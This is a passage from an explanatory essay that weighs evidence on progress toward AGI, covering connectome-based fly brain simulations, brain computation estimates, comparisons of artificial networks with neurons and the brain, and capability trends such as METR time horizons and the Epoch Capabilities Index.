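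When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it sticks out its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-tasting neurons, and the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions, so the response depended on the fly's particular wiring.

The model also made a prediction that surprised the researchers. Earlier research had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e help attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons discouraged feeding. When the researchers activated them in live flies, the flies became less likely to extend their proboscis for weak sugar water.

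Another test concerned how flies clean their antennae. Two groups of sensory neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. A simulation built from the map predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and an experiment confirmed this. In the simulation, inhibitory neurons cancel out the other group's effect. Someone who only read the map could easily have missed this and would probably have expected both groups to activate the neuron.

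Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of their model's 164 testable predictions were correct. This figure is less informative than it looks because most of the predictions came from one experiment in which the right answer was usually "no". They activated 106 types of neuron to see which would make a fly extend its proboscis, and only 14 did. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right in 87 per cent of cases, while the model was right in 95 per cent. The model also found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, which is much more impressive than the difference between those percentages. On the other predictions, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

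The fly model probably did better than the worm model partly because its predictions were easier. Most were about whether a neuron would fire or a fly would react, along short, well-studied paths from the senses to the muscles. The worm model had to predict how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons would respond. Shiu and colleagues expect their fly model to do badly in circuits that rely heavily on drifting molecules.

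The simulated fly brain is silent until someone stimulates it. Since inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, the model made some wrong predictions about inhibitory neurons. The model also leaves out the fly's internal states, such as hunger, and its connections never change, so it can't learn. An AGI has to learn, so simulating a feeding reflex correctly is only a small part of what a copy of an intelligent brain would have to do.

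Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, report that networks based on the connectome can also predict what neurons do in the fly's visual system. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring to predict that six types of cell belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and probably signal the orientation of what the fly sees. Experiments can now test these predictions.

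Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could simulate a brain without describing an astronomical number of interacting particles. The fly results count against this. Shiu and colleagues left out the particles and even the shapes of the neurons, and still correctly predicted things that nobody knew. Landgrebe and Smith, who accept partial models, could reply that feeding and grooming are only part of what a fly does. That's true, but this model contains nearly the whole brain, and experiments can now test how much of the brain's behaviour it predicts.

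### From flies to people

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, nearly ten times as many synapses as the fly connectome. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A sample of human cortex of about the same size contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

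A human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons, according to *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the research company Galois.

| Map | Neurons in the map | Share of the brain | Human neurons for each neuron in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | The whole nervous system | 285 million |
| Fruit fly, 2024 | 139,255 | The whole brain | 618,000 |
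| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 | 0.2 per cent | 717,000 |
| Human cortex, 2024 | About 16,000 | Less than a millionth | 5.4 million |

The largest complete connectome grew about 460-fold between 1986 and 2024, with nearly all of the growth at the end. The worm's connectome was the largest until 2023, when researchers mapped a fly larva with about 3,000 neurons, and the adult fly followed a year later. Growth this uneven makes the average rate a poor guide, but at that rate a complete connectome would reach human size in the early 2100s. Cost is a more definite obstacle. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because human neurons are harder to trace than those of a zebrafish larva.

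These obstacles may shrink, because researchers can keep a dead brain under a microscope for as long as the work takes. Recording activity in a living brain is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues write that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the neurons in worms, and they are usually too slow to detect each time a neuron fires. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. They may have a complete wiring diagram of the human brain long before they have the kind of measurements that Randi and colleagues needed for a worm.

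Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, to learn rules for inferring what a neuron does from its appearance and the molecules it contains. Researchers would then apply those rules to mammals. This will work only if the rules are similar enough in both. They may not be, since many of the worm's neurons use gradually varying signals, while a mammal's neurons mostly fire in spikes.

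Whole-brain emulation aims to copy a particular brain in a computer so well that the copy behaves as the original does. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate Rapaport's distinction between emulation and simulation with the example of an LLM trained on someone's diary. The LLM might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory itself, or would report that it had none.

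By this standard, the field is at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them. Engineers have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with simplified neurons and no human wiring diagram to follow, so these simulations are tests of the computers. Researchers also haven't settled which biological details an emulation needs. Their report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so slow progress so far may partly reflect a lack of effort. Zanichelli, Shiu and their coauthors are not neutral about whether the field deserves more people, but they are frank about how much is missing.

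### A chip with a perfect map

Even with a complete map of a brain and a complete recording of its activity, neuroscientists would find it hard to tell whether their methods had led them to the right explanation, because nobody knows what the right explanation is. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a chip that people do understand, which was used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console.

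The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and mapped every connection, much as researchers do for a brain. With that map, they could simulate the chip accurately enough to run its games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three kinds of behaviour.

Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the right parts, such as a circuit that adds two numbers. The chip keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers. An adder consists of simpler circuits, which consist of transistors. A successful analysis should have found this arrangement of parts within parts.

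Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain, so Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference, and removing some of the rest stopped only one game. A careless researcher might conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is specialized for that game, when in fact it does something simple, such as helping to add numbers, that the other games happened not to need.

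They also looked for transistors whose activity followed what was on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found several that closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot, though none had anything directly to do with brightness. When a program sorted the transistors by their connections, it found several types, although the chip has only one. The average activity of different regions showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

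Jonas and Kording searched for patterns across all the transistors at once and found the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. They also detected influences of one region on another, some real and some mistaken. But none of their methods revealed how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

This is a serious problem for the claim that maps show how brains work. A brain is far more complicated than this chip, and nobody has data nearly this good for one. But Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains and processors differ in many ways, that they used standard methods, and that they watched the chip only while it was starting each game. If they had made it do the same sum repeatedly, removing transistors might have taught them more. A researcher who already suspected that the chip contained an adder might well have found it.

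The experiment also shows that people can simulate a chip from its map without understanding how the chip works. The enthusiasts who built the simulation didn't rely on any of the analyses that failed. They needed to know only how the transistors connect and what a single transistor does. This supports the idea of copying a brain and, like the evolution of the brain, counts against the claim that progress requires a theory. But every transistor in the chip follows the same simple rule, which engineers know exactly. Nobody knows the rules for neurons nearly as well, which causes most of the trouble in simulating the worm.

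### Cars and horses

Fredkin's point that people can fly without understanding feathers also applies to brain maps. Galois makes the same point using the car, which engineers built to replace the horse, presumably without studying closely how horses work. If this is right, sceptics can't use the failure to simulate a worm as evidence that AGI is far away. Computers learned to play chess and translate languages while nobody could simulate one.

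But the comparison counts equally against treating brain maps as evidence of progress. If engineers build AGI as they built the car, a better connectome doesn't bring it any closer. And a map of a fly's brain isn't evidence that LLMs are on the right path, since nobody builds LLMs from connectomes. The argument from brain maps works only if engineers will either copy a brain or borrow something from one.

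Galois thinks AGI researchers may have to borrow from neuroscience, but that neuroscience lacks some of the theories they need. Scientists know a great deal about single neurons and a fair amount about which regions of the brain do what, but they have few theories of how groups of neurons produce abilities such as language and complex reasoning. Galois suggests that this gap may be holding back human-like AGI. Such theories would describe the brain at a level comparable to a chip's adders and registers, which Jonas and Kording's methods missed. The theory of innate rewards that Byrnes and Marblestone favour is one attempt to fill the gap.

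The fly research has begun to produce explanations at this level. For example, Shiu and colleagues suggested why one group of sensory neurons sets off antenna grooming and another barely affects the grooming neuron. But nobody has a comparable explanation of how a person follows an argument. Studying more animals may not provide one because, as Galois notes, much of human intelligence is missing in other animals or hard to study in them. Researchers would need to study human brains, for which they have the smallest maps and the most limited recordings.

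Unlike other ways to build an AGI, copying a human brain wouldn't require anyone to identify what today's AI lacks, because a good enough copy would include it. Researchers also wouldn't have to settle their disagreements about world models, symbols and rewards first. The fly model's correct predictions are some evidence of progress along this path, because they are more likely if wiring supplies much of what a copy needs than if it doesn't. But they are weak evidence that anyone will reach AGI this way, since a human copy would need about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly model and would also have to learn.

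## How artificial networks compare with the brain

Besides mapping brains, researchers can measure how closely artificial networks have come to resemble them. They can compare how much computing each does, how its parts work and learn, and what happens inside it when it processes the same sentence. Sceptics who say that the gap between brains and computers hasn't narrowed need measurements like these to support their claim.

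### How much computing a brain does

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it does each second. A brain doesn't do arithmetic this way, so its speed can't be measured directly in FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task a brain can, if the software already existed. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

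The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals between neurons. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the brain's synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second in total. A simple model needs about one FLOP to work out a signal's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case real synapses are more complicated. The low figures give 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high figures give 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

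This amount of computation, divided among about 10¹¹ neurons, comes to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, which is also enough to run various simplified models of when a neuron fires. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range and that other kinds of signal, such as drifting molecules, add little computation. Randi and colleagues found that drifting molecules matter in the worm, but simulating a chemical that spreads slowly over many neurons takes far fewer calculations than simulating millions of separate spikes.

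Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the layer of neurons at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec had assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The estimates for the brain therefore run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a range so wide that it hardly tests the first method.

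Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the minimum needed.

### Thirty years of thinking

A brain doing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30, since 30 years is about 950 million seconds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

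| Assumed speed of a brain (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training, compared with those 30 years | Grok 4's training, compared with those 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,200 times as much | 53,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 22 times as much | 530 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | About a fifth | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/45,000 | 1/1,900 |

Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 figure as low-precision, and it based its Grok 4 figure largely on public statements from xAI that were often vague. But even a threefold error would be small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

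If 10¹⁵ is about right, Goertzel's explanation that AI failed because computers were too weak no longer works. By late 2025 the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Companies have trained their models with as much computing as a human brain does in many lifetimes, and on far more text than any child hears, but by most definitions they still don't have an AGI. Deutsch could fairly say he expected this, because he never thought speed was the problem.

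However, Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for running a finished mind, and creating one by training may take much more computing. An image-recognition network he cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so a company could have 500 lifetimes of computing and still not have enough to make up for evolution.

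Computers are also still far less energy-efficient than brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 5 megawatt-hours over 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 310 gigawatt-hours, nearly 60,000 times as much. This inefficiency makes AI more expensive to run and train, but it wouldn't disqualify a system from being an AGI.

Sceptics also have to explain why models took on more kinds of task as the computing used to train them grew. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to three years of brain activity at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Companies then trained models with the equivalent of hundreds and later thousands of years, and the range of tasks widened. We would expect this if general intelligence depends partly on the amount of computing, but not if extra computing only made narrow programs better at the tasks they already did. Deutsch can reply that doing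 more kinds of task is still only capability progress.

### A forecast based on computing power

People can always explain a trend after it has happened, so a forecast is a better test. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computing its training would require and how soon companies would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the forecast in 2026.

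Cotra could not directly know how much computing an AGI would need, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, which she called biological anchors. For some, she started with the human brain and varied how far ahead the machine would have to plan, from seconds to years. For another, she added up the computing done by the brains of all the animals in our evolutionary history. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts that total at 10⁴¹ FLOP, while Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵. Over 90 per cent of the total comes from nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*.

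Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which most people who make such forecasts now consider late. She had expected effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. In Epoch's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the expected rate gives an increase of about 600-fold and the measured rate about 140,000-fold.

She was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her main mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a program from 2012 halved about every 16 months. She lowered that pace to about 30 per cent a year, whereas Epoch estimated 200 per cent for leading models. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, the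 projected date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

As the forecast predicted, AI kept improving as computing grew, without needing a new approach that nobody could have put into the model. Sceptics might have disputed that prediction. But nobody has yet tested Cotra's estimate of how much computing is enough. Astral Codex Ten says that her anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it "subjectively feels" it has to go, but a sceptic wouldn't accept a feeling about the remaining distance as evidence. The 2030 date can't count as a success yet either, because it hasn't arrived.

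A reader named David Schneider-Joseph found a more serious weakness, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* describes. Cotra estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. So this part of her model barely depended on how good AI software was in 2020, and it can't show that the software had been getting closer to the brain.

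*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the whole method. Averaging several guesses reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, as with several surveys of a malaria programme. It doesn't help if the person making the guesses has no idea how intelligence works. For example, the amount of thinking that nematodes did probably had no bearing on how people became intelligent. The same post points out that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much computing power for training as GPT-4, whereas each earlier version had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models work for longer on each answer.

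Holden Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes more modest use of the forecast, setting limits on AI timelines rather than predicting a date. That is a better way to read it. If an AGI needs no more computing than evolution used, then enough computing will eventually produce one by some method, however wasteful. But this also assumes that somebody knows what to do with the computing, which the sceptics deny.

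### Neurons and artificial units

An artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. This is close to how scientists pictured a neuron in the 1950s. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) says a model called the perceptron appeared in that decade.

A neuron in the cortex has thousands of inputs spread over branches called dendrites, and the branches do some of the processing. Many of the synapses have NMDA receptors, molecules whose response depends on the voltage around them. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and it can last for tens of milliseconds. A model that only adds up the inputs leaves out these interactions and their duration.

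In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured the difference by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron. A network with a single hidden unit could predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a simple model neuron much like those in Shiu's fly brain would fire. Imitating a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each.

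*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, published in a journal in 2021, reports that a network needed five to eight layers to imitate one modelled cortical neuron. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the modelled neuron, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, ELSC, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 artificial units. Human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitated modelled human neurons less well than modelled rat neurons.

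A sceptic could use this to argue that artificial networks are much further from brains than they look. Carlsmith calculated that using a network like this for every neuron could require about 10²¹ FLOP/s. In that case, the computation used to train Grok 4 would equal less than a week of a brain's activity, and Goertzel's excuse could be valid again.

But the number of layers partly reflects the kind of network that Beniaguev and colleagues used. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial unit with a built-in memory that fades at several different speeds. With a few thousand adjustable numbers, it matched the same kind of detailed neuron model that the earlier networks had needed millions to match. If a computer uses each of 5,000 numbers for two operations every millisecond, simulating a neuron takes 10⁷ FLOP/s and simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁸. This rough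 estimate is ten times above Carlsmith's range instead of ten thousand times.

It is also unclear whether a brain uses all this complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a computer model of a neuron receiving artificial inputs, and nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a neuron in a living animal. Much of what the neuron can do may be irrelevant to thinking.

Even if the complexity of neurons matters, the experiment showed that enough simple units can reproduce it. The difference between neurons and artificial units therefore affects how many units a network needs, but gives no reason to think that artificial networks are made of the wrong material, like the rocks in the tower analogy. Researchers can now test whether the more complicated parts are worth the extra computation. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*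 (2026) uses the fading-memory units to vary the complexity of each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, and vice versa.

### How a brain could learn

LLMs learn by backpropagation. The network produces an answer, and the training program measures its error. The program then works backward from the last layer to the first, calculating for each connection whether strengthening it would have made the error larger or smaller. It changes every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next example.

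Nobody knows how a brain could carry out backpropagation, the rule used to train artificial networks, and *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* calls this a key open question. A synapse deep in the brain can respond to the two neurons it joins, but a mistake in a spoken sentence may depend on millions of other synapses between it and the mouth. To follow the rule exactly, the brain would need a second set of connections to carry signals backward, with strengths that match those of the forward connections.

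The brain may coordinate learning across layers of neurons by keeping feedback separate from sensory information. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, simulated neurons that receive sensory information in one compartment and feedback from higher areas in another, as large neurons in the cortex do. Because the two don't mix, a neuron can use the feedback to adjust its connections without confusing the two. Neurons in different layers could then coordinate their learning, and the network learned to sort images better than a network with one layer. This suggests that the dendrites that make a neuron hard to imitate may also help it learn.

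This is evidence that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but not that any brain does. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) provides similar evidence. It applied the perceptron's learning rule, an ancestor of backpropagation, to a detailed model of a cortical neuron and used it to classify up to 2,000 patterns. This shows that a neuron's complexity doesn't prevent this kind of learning, though Moldwin and Segev supplied the rule themselves.

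*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* notes that networks trained to recognise images or navigate develop units like the neurons in the brain areas that do those jobs, including the grid cells that help animals navigate. The review suggests that the brain may therefore use learning algorithms similar to those that train the networks. This is weak evidence, because different learning rules can arrive at the same solution if a problem has only a few good ones.

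### Predicting brain activity from a language model

The most direct comparison is between the activity of a brain and a network as they process the same thing. Researchers use what *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* calls encoding models, which predict how a nervous system responds to what it senses. For language, they record the brain activity of people reading or listening to a text, and give the same text to an LLM. The LLM represents each word, in the context of the words before it, as a long list of numbers. The researchers find the weighted sum of those numbers that best fits the recordings for part of the text, then test how well the same weights predict the recordings for the rest.

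In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of human brain activity. For some sets of recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that any model could have predicted, given the noise in the data. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded activity from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients listening to a podcast. They found traces of a word in the brain activity before the speaker said it, and concluded that the brain, like an LLM, is constantly predicting the next word.

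These results are striking if they hold up, because nobody designed LLMs to resemble a brain. But Schrimpf and colleagues also found that some networks predicted brain activity fairly well before any training, when their connection strengths were still random. Those networks had not yet learned anything about language, so something other than learning must have contributed to their performance.

Nima Hadidi and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the match comes from simpler features, such as a sentence's length and its position in a passage. Brain activity changes over the course of a passage regardless of what the words mean, and an LLM's numbers contain the position of each word. The way researchers divide the data can also inflate a model's score. Brain signals drift slowly, so two recordings made a few seconds apart look alike. If one is used to fit a model and the other to test it,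 the model can score well because the recordings were close together in time, even if it captures nothing about language.

Goldstein's result has a similar problem. After "salt and", the next word is probably "pepper", so a researcher can guess "pepper" from the activity of a brain that is still responding to "salt". Inés Schönmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that the supposed signs of prediction also appear in the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything, when researchers analyse it in place of brain activity.

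These criticisms make the high scores much weaker evidence that the models work like the brain, since a model could get much of its score without doing so. Jonas and Kording's brightness-tracking transistors show the same risk of inferring how a system works from a correlation. The criticisms don't rule out a likeness, however. The brain may well predict words, and some of the match may remain once researchers account for length, position and the similarity between neighbouring words.

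### Whether likeness matters

If a better study found a strong match between an LLM and the brain's language areas, it would support the claim that the LLM processes language somewhat as people do. But language isn't the whole of intelligence. In 2016, Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley described people who had lost nearly all their language to brain damage but could still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. A match in the areas those people had lost would explain little about how they could still reason.

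In 2020, Carlsmith noted that networks trained to label pictures were among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex. But the same networks made mistakes that no person would make, and grouped pictures that people would never put together. A match with brain activity therefore can't replace tests of how a machine handles unfamiliar input.

Differences between LLMs and brains are also weak evidence. LLMs have simpler parts, use far more energy and probably learn by a different rule, but Fredkin's point about feathers applies here. A difference counts against LLMs when it explains something they can't do, such as learning after release. Sceptics would have a specific reason to say that LLMs have the wrong design if someone showed that networks with brain-like dendrites or a more local learning rule could keep learning without forgetting, and that networks without them couldn't.

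## What wider abilities and higher test scores show

An LLM could be a step toward AGI even if every part of it differs from a brain, so its abilities are evidence too. Since 2023 the best LLMs have taken on more kinds of tasks, improved on very different tests at the same time and completed longer tasks. A machine that was becoming more general would presumably make these gains, so many people count them as progress toward AGI.

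### One system, many tasks

Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, went further in *Nature* in 2026 and argued that AGI is already here. Johnson summarises their argument for the university. They start by dropping requirements that no person could meet. They say a machine can be intelligent without knowing everything, since nobody does, and even if it sometimes makes things up, since people have false memories. They argue that it doesn't need a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

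Chen and colleagues then look for the kind of evidence that convinces us that other people are intelligent. The lowest level is ordinary conversation. The next is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They think the best LLMs have reached the expert level.

The claim that language models have reached the conversational level is easy to accept. In March 2025 another group at the university reported that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. But since GPT-4.5 outscored real people, the test probably measures how well a participant can act human.

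The expert level is harder to interpret. If a woman wins a medal in physics, we can safely assume she could learn to use a new coffee machine and still remember how next week, because these abilities nearly always come together in people. But an LLM may win the medal and retain nothing from yesterday's conversation. The same result therefore supports a weaker conclusion about a machine than about a person, and researchers have to test machines for abilities they would take for granted in people. Chen and colleagues could reply that someone with amnesia is still intelligent. That's true, but such a person would struggle to learn a new trade, and learning unfamiliar tasks is part of what AGI means.

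The claim that AI is getting closer to AGI is easier to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defended it in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), a month after the release of GPT-5, which had disappointed many users. He argued that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4, just as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, but that people noticed less because OpenAI and its competitors had released so many models in between.

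He also pointed to forecasts. In 2022, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Results like this are evidence against the view that AI progress would stall, but not against Deutsch's argument.

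In a comment on Zvi's post, Thane Ruthenis agreed that rapid AI progress is "indisputable" but denied that any of it was progress toward AGI. He imagined a flowchart that lists what a generally intelligent being would do after every possible sequence of observations. Given unlimited computing power, the flowchart would behave just like an AGI, although it would only be a list. A flowchart that people could build would be much smaller and would copy an AGI badly.

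Ruthenis compares the training of LLMs to Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. AI companies pay experts in one field after another to write questions and examples of reasoning, and then train models on them. Cyc's staff spent 2,000 person-years entering 30 million statements, and general intelligence never emerged.

The flowchart comparison explains how a model could improve at many unrelated tasks without becoming more general, since someone may have produced each improvement separately. But a flowchart can't answer a question its makers left out, whereas the olympiad models solved problems written after they were trained. Ruthenis could reply that those problems resembled earlier ones. He and Zvi would then disagree about how unfamiliar a task can be before a model fails, which experiments can test. Ruthenis also gave about a 20 per cent chance that LLMs would become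 powerful enough to transform the world, though he still would not have called them AGI.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

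METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, far too little to change the overall trend. It then estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they cannot show whether the trend has continued.

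Longer horizons may mean that models have gained new abilities or only that they make fewer mistakes. If a model had the same chance of ruining a job in every minute of work, and couldn't recover, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would correspond to an 18 per cent chance of failure per minute, and a horizon of 214 minutes to a 0.3 per cent chance. GPT-5 could then have got its longer horizon just by making fewer mistakes. In real jobs, though, a programmer who makes a mistake can notice it and fix it. A model that finishes a three-hour job has probably done some of that too, and noticing and fixing mistakes is useful in almost any kind of work.

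Horizons also depend on which tasks METR chooses. It needs tasks with a clear description and a result it can score, and most office work has neither. Employees spend part of a typical day finding out what their boss wants. Ruthenis mentioned other METR results that fit this worry, in which AI tools often made programmers less productive and models wrote code that wasn't good enough for project owners to accept. Those results came from 2025 models, which had much shorter horizons.

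### One number for everything

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, much as a school could compare pupils who sat different exams by using the pupils who sat both. According to two of Epoch's pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, the top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, in September 2026. The increase was about 10 points a year in the first period and about 16 points a year in the second. The points have no absolute meaning, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is a fifth more capable than one that scores 125.

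The index gives each model one number, which treats all its abilities as if they rose and fell together, so it can't be evidence that they do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether they do with a method from psychology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, contributes to performance on all of them.

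To look for a general factor in AI, Krakauer made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. He rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that benchmarks with more scattered scores would not count for more. He then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The share of the total variation it accounts for shows how well one number per model could replace the whole table.

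This share depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, which isn't negative, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance ranges from 20 per cent when the benchmarks are unrelated (r = 0) to 100 per cent when the models' scores have the same order and relative spacing on all five (r = 1). For human mental tests, the share is usually 40 to 60 per cent.

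Nineteen models had results on all five of Krakauer's main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores. To check that this wasn't chance, he separately shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real connection between benchmarks. In 95 per cent of the shuffled tables, the first component accounted for no more than about 41 per cent of the variation.

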